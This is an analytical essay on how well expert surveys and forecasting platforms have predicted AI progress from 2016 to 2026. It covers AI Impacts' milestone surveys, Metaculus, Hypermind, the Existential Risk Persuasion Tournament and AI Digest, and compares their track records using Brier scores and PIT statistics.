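The State of AI Report gives no probabilities for its predictions, but the organisers of one series of surveys have asked AI researchers for probabilities in four different years, using almost the same questions each time. Much of the apparent difference in accuracy between the first two surveys comes from how and when the writer Scott Alexander graded them. In his 2023 grading, the forecasts from 2016 looked accurate and those from 2022 looked far too slow.

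### What the researchers were asked

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in May and June 2016. Of the people they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Some questions were about when AI would be able to reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker or writing a good high school history essay. Each respondent was asked about only a few milestones, so some milestones received as few as 24 answers.

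Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

The organisers repeated the survey between June and August 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses (a 17% response rate) from authors at the same two conferences. Nearly all the questions were unchanged, but about 94% of the respondents were new.

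### Alexander's grading

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander judged when AI first reached each milestone and compared that year with the median forecast. The table shows the 11 milestones he considered met in at least one of his two gradings.

| Milestone | Median, 2016 survey | Median, 2022 survey | Year met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group images into unfamiliar classes | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 |
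| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from a video | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 (2016 grading only) |
| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 (2016 grading only) |
| Learn to sort lists of very large numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
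| Answer questions without a definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

For the 2016 survey, Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later, and saw no consistent bias. For the 2022 survey, he counted nine that came earlier and none that came later. Eight of those nine came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of happening.

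He marked the 3D model and speech transcription as met when grading the 2016 survey, but as not yet met when grading the 2022 survey. If he had used the same verdicts for both, the 2022 count would have been 11 to zero.

His count of late milestones for 2016 is also hard to reproduce. AI met three milestones after their median dates (images, sorting and simple factual questions), although the first was only half a year late. Five more had passed their dates without being met: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of play. That makes eight, or nine counting translation, which was due during 2023. By this measure, the 2016 forecasts were slightly too early.

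The apparent balance of the 2016 survey depends on the choice of median. Alexander used only the answers from respondents who had named years, whereas Grace and colleagues combined both versions of the question. Combining them moves the median for the history essay from 2023 to 2026. With the combined medians, at least nine milestones came early and only four were overdue by mid-2023.

### A Brier score for the 2016 survey

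Levermore (2023) scored the same 2016 forecasts by comparing probabilities with outcomes in February 2023. He used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, although 6.5 years had passed, to allow for the definition of feasibility. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine milestones to be met by then, and judged that ten had been. His verdicts matched the 2016 grading in the table except for the history essay, which he thought AI had not yet mastered. The two gradings are not independent, because he and Alexander had discussed individual verdicts.

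The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore tested whether other forecasts would have done better. Multiplying all the waiting times by 1.5 raised the score to 0.26, dividing them by 1.5 raised it to 0.29, and shuffling the forecasts among the milestones raised it to 0.31. Respondents therefore seem to have been about right on the overall pace and to have had some idea of which milestones would come first.

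But a score of 0.21 is not impressive, because anyone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored the same. The method may also have been too harsh on the respondents, because Levermore rounded most probabilities down to 10% or 50%. The score also rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his verdicts on two milestones.

The accurate total also masked errors that cancelled between subjects, as errors can between periods. AI had advanced faster than forecast in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Of the five milestones overdue in 2023, three were games and one was folding laundry.

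### Why no forecast from 2022 could be late

Every median in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so when Alexander graded it in 2023, a milestone could be early or pending but not late. Because of this bias from early grading, described in an earlier section, even good forecasts could have produced a count of nine early and none late. The 2016 grading had a milder form of the same problem. All six of its early milestones had a median of 2026, and other milestones with that median could not yet be late.

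The remedy is to compare the number of milestones that respondents expected AI to meet by the grading date with the number it met. For a fair comparison, the analyst should first remove milestones that AI had met before the survey began. By Alexander's dates, the 2022 survey included three of these (poker, image grouping and Python code), which the organisers had left in to keep the questions the same. Removing them leaves 29 milestones, of which AI met six within about a year.

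To estimate the expected number from the median dates, the analyst has to assume how the probability builds up over time. Under a constant yearly risk, a median of *m* years implies a 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*) probability of arrival in the first year, or 13% for a five-year median. This is probably too high, because the median in the 2016 survey was typically about twice as far away as the 10% date, so respondents thought arrival in the first year was unlikely. A gamma distribution whose median is 2.5 times as far away as its 10% date gives only 2% in the first year for a five-year median. The table uses the gamma distribution for the lower figure in each range and a constant risk for the higher one.

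| Survey and grading date | Milestones open at the start | Expected to be met | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, after one year | 32 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0 |
| 2016, in February 2023 | 32 | about 9 (Levermore's estimate) | 10 |
| 2022, after one year | 29 | 0.7 to 3.5 | 6 |

The 2022 forecasts still look too slow, but the strength of the evidence depends on the assumption. If the milestones were independent, the chance of six or more being met would be 13% when 3.5 are expected, but only about 1 in 10,000 when 0.7 are expected.

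The six milestones were not independent, however. According to Alexander, ChatGPT alone met five of them when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Judging by the forecasts he quotes, these were sorting, explaining game moves and the three kinds of question answering. Respondents had put them between four and ten years away. Because a single release met all five, they are close to one surprise, and the effective sample size is nearer to two than to six.

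The finding that eight of nine milestones came before their 10% dates is also weaker than it sounds. Milestones that AI had met before the survey come before any future date a respondent could name. ChatGPT was released about four months after the survey closed, so its five milestones would have come before any 10% date a year or more away.

The definition of feasibility, however, suggests that those five milestones were already feasible when respondents answered in the summer. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so a leading laboratory could have reached them within a year. If so, the respondents misjudged what AI could already do, and their forecasts were wrong from the start. Seeing milestones that AI had already reached may have confused them and led them to assume that the question meant something harder. Alexander considers this explanation, but points out that they gave similar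 answers for the milestones that ChatGPT later met, which nobody had publicly reached at the time.

### Answers at a fixed distance

Alexander suggests that respondents named a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date for each milestone. He compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. A researcher who thinks a problem is hard but solvable might say "six years" whether asked in 2016 or 2022.

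This habit can make one survey look right and the next one wrong. Suppose AI meets a milestone in year *T*, and respondents surveyed in year *s* always say that it is *d* years away. Then

Outcome minus forecast = *T* − (*s* + *d*)

Suppose respondents always forecast that AI will meet a milestone in *d* = 7 years, and AI meets it in *T* = 2023. A 2016 survey then gives a forecast of 2023, which is exactly right. A 2022 survey gives 2029, which is six years too late, and a 2010 survey would have given 2017, six years too early. The mean bias over the three surveys is zero, although only one was accurate. Respondents use the same rule in every survey, so a difference in calibration between surveys does not show that forecasters got better or worse.

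If respondents had kept to fixed distances, the median dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. If they had kept to fixed dates, the medians would not have moved at all. Alexander found that the typical milestone moved three years, halfway between the two. (The mean was only about one year, because three milestones moved 14 to 29 years earlier.)

But few milestones moved by three years. Eight moved by exactly one year and 12 by between five and eight, apparently because respondents favour round numbers. In 2022, 22 of the 32 medians were exactly five or ten years away. A milestone whose median stayed at ten years away moved six calendar years later, because six years had passed between the surveys. One whose median dropped from ten years away to five moved only one year later, even though respondents thought it was much closer than before.

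The habit also makes it hard to tell which milestones will come first. Alexander reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 respondents expected and the actual order. The 2016 survey was not obviously better. Its median forecast was ten years both for the milestones that AI had met by 2023 and for those it had not. The 2022 median was five years for both groups.

Other evidence partly contradicts the fixed-distance explanation, which implies that milestones stay the same number of years away from one survey to the next. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey in which researchers placed several near-term milestones fewer years away than respondents had in 2016. However, AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey changed the wording of many questions, so most of its results are not directly comparable with those from 2016.

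### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, the organisers ran the survey again and invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, with around 250 estimates for each milestone. The organisers kept the same 32 milestones, whether or not AI had met them.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 milestones moving earlier and 11 moving later. If respondents had expected each milestone to be as many years away as in 2022, the dates would have moved one year later. The 2023 respondents therefore thought the typical milestone was about two years closer than the 2022 respondents had. The wider sample is unlikely to explain this, because Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among authors from the two original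 conferences. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys are a more plausible cause.

Respondents also answered two broader questions: when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do so for every occupation. The table shows the dates by which respondents gave each a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Responses | All tasks | Years away | All occupations |
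|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The December 2024 figures come from a survey that the organisers published in September 2026, as described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the organisers sampled from.

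For the question about all tasks, respondents did not keep the date a fixed number of years away in any of these intervals. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, whereas a fixed distance would have moved it to 2067. After that, it moved earlier in both surveys. For the question about all occupations, the date instead moved 26 years later by 2022 and then 66 years earlier. Researchers may use fixed distances for milestones a few years away, for which they tend to say "five" or "ten", but they do not answer this way in general.

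These dates depend heavily on method. In 2023, respondents who named years for all tasks gave a median of 17 years, while those who gave probabilities implied 34. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined tasks and occupations, fitted and averaged the answers differently, and got 2073 for the same survey. An analyst can compare surveys only by treating them all the same way. Even then, the dates are rough estimates, according to Grace in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, and she sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

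The later surveys show that respondents changed their forecasts, but not that their calibration improved. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave several of its new milestones, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch, at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. It is too soon to say that such forecasts placed the milestones too far in the future.

### Grading again in late 2026

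By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 median dates in the 2016 survey will have passed, compared with 11 by the end of 2023. Alexander had already counted six of the 17 additional milestones as early. The other 11 include recognising an object from a single image, assembling any Lego set, reading a text aloud like a human and composing a hit song. Each of these 11 counts as early if AI met it before its median date and as late otherwise, so the number of late milestones could roughly double or hardly change.

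Most of the 2022 survey cannot be checked yet, because only six of its medians fall before the end of 2026. AI met four of those milestones by 2023. The other two are Angry Birds (median 2024) and StarCraft (median 2025). Even if AI has still not mastered either game, the count would be nine milestones early and two late, because the remaining medians are all in 2027 or later.

It is more useful to compare the expected and observed numbers of milestones met. Under the two assumptions used above, the 2022 forecasts imply that AI should have met between 10 and 12 of the 29 open milestones by October 2026. It had met six by mid-2023. If it has met about five of the other 23 since then, the forecasts were roughly right in total, and the six met in the first year came unusually early. If it has met 15 of them, the forecasts put the milestones much too late. The grader should apply the same standards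 to both surveys, since a stricter reading of "as well as a human" can change many verdicts at once.

### Evidence of a change between the surveys

The clearest errors in the 2022 survey are the forecasts for the three milestones that AI had already met. A forecast of 2027 for winning at poker, for example, was wrong when it was made if AI did so in 2019. But these errors do not show that respondents had become worse at forecasting since 2016. By Alexander's dates, AI had met none of the 32 milestones before the 2016 survey, so the earlier respondents had no opportunity to make the same error.

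Comparing the first year after each survey is fairer because it gives both sets of forecasts the same amount of time. AI met none of 32 milestones in the year after the 2016 survey and six of 29 in the year after the 2022 survey. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 if the milestones are independent. If ChatGPT's five milestones count as one event, the counts are roughly zero and two, and the difference is not significant.

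There is modest evidence that AI progress around 2022 was faster than researchers expected, at least in language. This change in how the forecasts compared with events may come mostly from faster progress rather than worse judgement. The evidence that the researchers' own views changed is stronger for the period after ChatGPT, when they moved most of their dates earlier. The 2022 forecasts can be tested better at the end of 2027, when 22 of the 32 median dates will have passed.

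## Forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue, 2021 to 2026

The milestone surveys asked when AI would be able to do something. Other forecasters have predicted numbers for a fixed date, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. These questions resolve on schedule however fast progress is, so they avoid the bias from early grading. The results suggest that forecasts made until about 2022 underestimated benchmark progress and that later ones did not. But the forecasters and the questions changed over the same years, and some records contain only two or three outcomes.

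### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, graded the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023, using the Metaculus aggregate forecast at the time each question closed. Prieto reversed the scale where a lower number meant faster progress, so a PIT near 1 always means that progress was faster than forecast.

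Over all 69 questions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the hypothesis that the PIT values were uniform. The table splits the questions by subject and was calculated from the results Prieto published for each question.

| Subject | Questions | Mean PIT | Above central 50% | Inside | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0.24 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
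| Number of papers | 17 | 0.23 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 0.44 | 15 | 31 | 23 |

Benchmark scores tended to exceed the forecasts, while the 37 outcomes on other subjects tended to fall short, with none above the central 50% of its forecast distribution. The pooled record contains roughly equal numbers of each group, so the opposite tilts cancel, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is about 0.15. The same cancellation occurs in the two-tilt example, where the tilts differ by period instead of subject.

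Prieto also regressed the PIT values on subject and found that each of the other three subjects differed from benchmarks (p < 0.01). The regression treats the questions as independent, but they cover only about 30 quantities, most of them at two or three dates. Averaging the PIT values for each quantity first gives a mean of 0.62 for the 13 benchmark quantities and 0.28 for the other 17. The difference is still clear (p ≈ 0.001).

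The evidence that the benchmark forecasts were too low in their own right is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.15. Excluding one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, lowers the p-value to 0.02. Nobody beat the existing record on that game, so the outcome was the lowest value forecasters could choose, and its PIT was 0 almost automatically.

The results also do not show that AI's practical importance grew more slowly than forecast. Prieto points out that most of the computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mainly run numerical simulations, and that six-month paper counts may depend on conference dates. The two worst misses on computing power were for graphics-card performance per dollar, which fell because card prices rose sharply after the pandemic.

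### The same forecasts by outcome date

All 69 questions closed between about September 2020 and April 2021, so the tournament's forecasts all belong to a single period and can't show whether forecasters changed. But the questions' outcomes are spread over about two years. The table gives the mean PIT for each group of outcomes, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Outcome date | Benchmarks | Other subjects | All |
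|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 0.77 (11) | 0.37 (13) | 0.55 (24) |
| Second half of 2021 and January 2022 | 0.65 (10) | 0.23 (12) | 0.42 (22) |
| Second half of 2022 and early 2023 | 0.47 (11) | 0.20 (12) | 0.33 (23) |

The mean PIT fell in both columns, so a different mix of subjects doesn't explain the change. Different quantities don't explain it either, because the tournament included 18 quantities in both the first and the last of these periods, and the PIT was lower in the last period for 14 of them. The average fall was 0.25, and a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.003. This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence because several quantities depend on the same events. For example, the fall in technology shares in 2022 affected both Alphabet's market value and a technology share fund.

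Forecasts for SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test, were too low for the first outcome date and too high for the next two. In early 2021, forecasters expected a record of about 90.7 by June 2021, 91.1 by January 2022 and 91.9 by February 2023. The actual record was 90.94 on all three dates, which put it at the 88th percentile of the forecast for the first date, the 35th for the second and the 11th for the third. Forecasters underestimated how soon the next improvement would come, then expected further improvements that had not happened by February 2023.

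The table can't separate the effect of the period from that of the horizon. Forecasters made their final predictions four to nine months before the first group of outcomes and about two years before the last group. Prieto found no relationship between horizon and log score, but the log score doesn't show the direction of an error.

The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. On this version of the score, higher is better and a uniform distribution over the allowed range gets zero. Many of the AI questions closed a year or more before the outcome, so the comparison is not a fair test of whether AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform distribution. Even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a uniform forecast on only two rolls in three, so a rate of 70% doesn't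 necessarily indicate poor forecasting.

An earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, had a different group of forecasters that included AI safety experts and some of the platform's best performers. Prieto found no evidence of bias in the 34 questions that had resolved. On the 23 yes/no questions, there was very weak evidence that the probabilities were too close to 50%. In the logistic recalibration model described earlier, the estimated slope would be about 2, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7.

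### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. The first outcomes came about ten months later.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
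| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU were above the crowd's 90% intervals. If the forecasts were calibrated and the benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more outcomes in four falling outside their intervals would be 5%. Part of the overconfidence may have come from the software, which limited how wide some of the distributions could be. But at least one experienced forecaster said this limit had not constrained his MATH forecast, and the outcome was far above his distribution too.

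The size of the MATH error depended on a single result. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. If Google had published the result a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts for MATH and MMLU results in June 2023. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH outcome, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU outcome, 86.4%, was at the 66th. On the same date, the Metaculus crowd had expected slightly more progress than he had, and he judged that it did slightly better.

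Although Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks of information and Steinhardt had publicly called their MMLU forecast too low, the MMLU outcome was still far outside their distribution. On MATH, they did better than Steinhardt, with a narrower distribution that contained the outcome. Three sets of forecasts for the same two questions, all made in the summer of 2022, therefore lead to different conclusions about whether forecasters had caught up.

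The two PIT values of 0.41 and 0.66 are weak evidence of calibration. Two independent outcomes would both land in the central half of a calibrated distribution a quarter of the time. These two were not independent, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and researchers set the MATH record by training GPT-4 further.

Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had listed possible improvements to MATH scores and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. By his estimate, the actual gain of about 18 points came from these sources:

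- 8 points from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2 points from more training data overall
- minus 1 point from less training on mathematical text

He had anticipated most of these factors but forgot that future models would be trained on more data and that a new model could be worse than its predecessor in some respects. He rated his reasoning as good but not great.

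### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent track records) about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other risks. Participants gave initial forecasts, tried to persuade one another where they disagreed, and then gave final forecasts.

The superforecasters' initial forecasts for MATH put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they had not accounted for this result, perhaps because they ran out of time. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage. The AI specialists' final median was 80%, close to Steinhardt's own forecast for 2024.

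In 2023, before the 2024 outcomes were known, Steinhardt graded the final forecasts against newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI specialists' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. All four would be 5% if the original forecasts were right. This method can find problems early, but it assumes that the newer forecasts are better. Metaculus had another year of data and had done well on the 2023 questions, but that record consisted of two outcomes.

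The institute has since graded 38 resolved questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress.

| Benchmark | Probability given to the outcome by AI specialists | By superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
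| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If these are the probabilities of a score at least as high as the one achieved, the specialists' PIT values were 0.79, 0.75 and 0.57, and the superforecasters' were 0.91, 0.93 and 0.80. If the three outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have an average PIT as high as the superforecasters' less than 1% of the time, and one as high as the specialists' 12% of the time. But all three benchmarks test language models, so the outcomes are probably correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance of an average as high as the superforecasters' would rise to about 12%.

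In the persuasion tournament, the specialists did better than the generalists. The researchers in the 2022 milestone survey were also specialists, but they did not do well at about the same time. The tournament asked for full probability distributions and gave participants months to revise them, whereas the survey respondents answered only once.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The table gives the median forecasts for seven numeric questions and the 80% intervals that some respondents added. The starting values include the results of the o3 model, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

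| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 129 of 149 (87%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 127 of 146 (87%) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 91 of 130 (70%) |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 109 of 127 (86%) |
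| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 101 of 132 (77%) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 64 of 111 (58%) |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 81 of 111 (73%) |

Total coverage was 702 of 906 intervals, or 77%, close to the nominal level. It was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for the other two questions. All the intervals for one question face the same outcome, so the survey provides seven observations instead of 906. Treating the intervals as independent would therefore make the evidence for a difference look far stronger than it is. Of the 21 possible pairs of questions, two have average coverage at least as low as the non-benchmark pair's, so the p-value is about 0.1.

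(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis. The coverage figure for that question may still refer to the lower score.)

The median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which could draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. Respondents expected more progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies often used it in announcements and would work hard to improve their scores. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it thought only 5 to 10% were faulty. OpenAI has since reported flawed tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so they may partly explain why scores were lower than forecast.

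The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, the closest of the seven, but errors from before and after o3 may have cancelled out. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24% within weeks of the benchmark's publication. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual outcome, while the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. The later forecasters made too much of o3's result, and their baseline was also generous, because it came from OpenAI's own tests and Epoch AI measured a best score of only about 19% for the same model.

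The largest error was on revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. This was partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from this higher base, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of the annual rate at the end of the year, but of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to the annual rate and only two to the total.

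Public concern was well below the forecast. An analyst who averaged the errors on revenue and public concern into a single measure of "real-world impact" could therefore conclude that the forecasts were about right.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its own models in each of four areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, and the other three events all happened. The expected number of events under the median forecasts was 1.55 out of three. If the events were independent, these forecasts gave a 12% chance that all three would happen, so the result is only weak evidence that the respondents' probabilities were too low.

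### The results by period and subject

The next table puts these records in order of forecast date. Horizons run from the final forecast to the outcome.

| Forecasts made | Forecasters | Subject and number of questions | Horizon | Outcomes compared with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Metaculus, invited experts and top forecasters | AI, mixed: 34 | Varied | No bias detected |
| 2020–2021 | Metaculus tournament | Benchmarks: 32 | 4–22 months | Higher (mean PIT 0.63) |
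| 2020–2021 | Metaculus tournament | Computing, papers, economy: 37 | 4–24 months | Lower (mean PIT 0.27) |
| Summer 2021 | Hypermind | Benchmarks: 4 | 10 months | 3 higher, 1 lower; 2 above the 90% interval |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | MATH and MMLU: 2 | 11 months | PIT 0.41 and 0.66 |
| August 2022 | Hypermind | MATH and MMLU: 2 | 10 months | 1 in range, 1 far higher |
| Autumn 2022 | AI specialists | Language benchmarks: 3 | About 2 years | Higher (mean PIT about 0.70) |
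| Autumn 2022 | Superforecasters | Language benchmarks: 3 | About 2 years | Higher (mean PIT about 0.88) |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Benchmarks: 5 | About 1 year | 4 higher, 1 lower; 81% coverage at a nominal 80% |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Revenue: 1 | About 1 year | About twice the median |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Public concern: 1 | About 1 year | About a third of the median |

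Only the tournament has enough full distributions for the tests from earlier sections to be useful. The AI Digest survey's aggregate is the median of the respondents' own medians, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains, so it has no spread and therefore no PIT.

The benchmark rows are consistent with forecasters having corrected for earlier underestimation. The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far too low, and by 2025 the typical error was small compared with the respondents' stated uncertainty. However, outcomes still exceeded the median forecast in four of the five benchmark questions for 2025, compared with three of four in Hypermind's first year. If forecasters improved, their errors became smaller but perhaps no less likely to be underestimates.

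### Did forecasters correct themselves?

Testing whether forecasters changed would ideally involve following the same people over time. Hypermind comes closest, since the same platform forecast MMLU in 2021 and 2022, and the outcome was far above its distribution both times. Metaculus seemed to improve between its 2020–2021 benchmark forecasts and those of July 2022, but the later forecasts cover only two outcomes. In 2022, the differences between groups of forecasters were at least as large as any change over time. An analyst would therefore see a correction when comparing Hypermind's 2021 forecasts with Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts, but not with the superforecasters'.

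The AI Digest respondents are even harder to compare with earlier forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. In the milestone survey of December 2024, researchers put the equivalent date at 2042. People who expect fast progress may forecast benchmarks well in a fast year without having corrected any error in their forecasting. But in the AI Digest survey, the benchmark forecasts of respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than those of respondents who expected them later (p = 0.39).

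The questions changed as well. Most of the tournament's benchmarks tested image recognition or older language tasks, and by 2022 progress on some of them had stopped. The benchmarks in the 2025 survey tested research, programming and computer use, which AI companies were working hard to improve. Standardising by subject would not correct for this change, because "benchmark" covers tasks on which AI improves at very different rates. Only MATH and MMLU recur across forecast dates. Comparing forecasts for just these two weakens the evidence of a general correction, because Hypermind's MMLU forecast and the superforecasters' forecasts for both benchmarks were still too low in the second half of 2022.

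Chance is difficult to rule out with so few outcomes. If the true mean PIT was 0.63 before 2022 and 0.5 afterwards, the sample-size formula from an earlier section gives

*n* = 7.85 × (1/12 + 1/12) / 0.13² ≈ 77

independent questions in each period for 80% power, where 1/12 is the variance of a uniform PIT. Even the tournament's 32 benchmark questions fall well short of this, and the later records have between two and five each.

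*Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* analyzes the platform's 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI. Their average Brier score was 0.207, which critics had described as close to chance. In the paper's repeated simulations of outcomes from perfectly calibrated forecasts, the score was worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, so the score alone can't show that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

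The evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark results before 2022 is stronger than the evidence that they corrected this afterwards. Two very different sets of forecasts from 2020 and 2021 were too low on benchmarks, although the result for the larger set is sensitive to a single Atari game. The later forecasts could reflect a correction, better forecasters answering easier questions, or no change in bias and a few lucky outcomes.

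The pattern across subjects isn't stable either. In the tournament, benchmarks did better than forecast and economic indicators did worse, which fits the idea that AI improves quickly on tests but affects the economy less than people expect. In 2025, the benchmark forecasts were about right and revenue was twice the forecast. The tournament's economic questions covered broad measures such as technology share prices and the software industry's contribution to GDP, while the 2025 question covered three AI companies. These measures can easily move in opposite directions, so the reversal doesn't show that forecasters went from optimism to pessimism about AI's economic effects.

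A stronger test would fix the hypothesis before the outcomes are known. After Prieto's analysis in 2023, Metaculus opened a question on how much its community would continue to underestimate benchmark progress. A mean of about 0.5 corresponds to calibrated forecasts, and a higher mean to continued underestimation. The platform is the same as in Prieto's analysis, but the forecasters and benchmarks may differ.

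AI Digest has also repeated its survey for 2026. If it matches the answers of people who took part in both years, it can check whether they raised their revenue forecasts enough. It could also fit a full distribution to each respondent's median and 80% interval, which would give the aggregate a PIT for every question. With about seven numeric questions a year, several of which depend on the same models, detecting anything but a very large change in calibration would still take many years.
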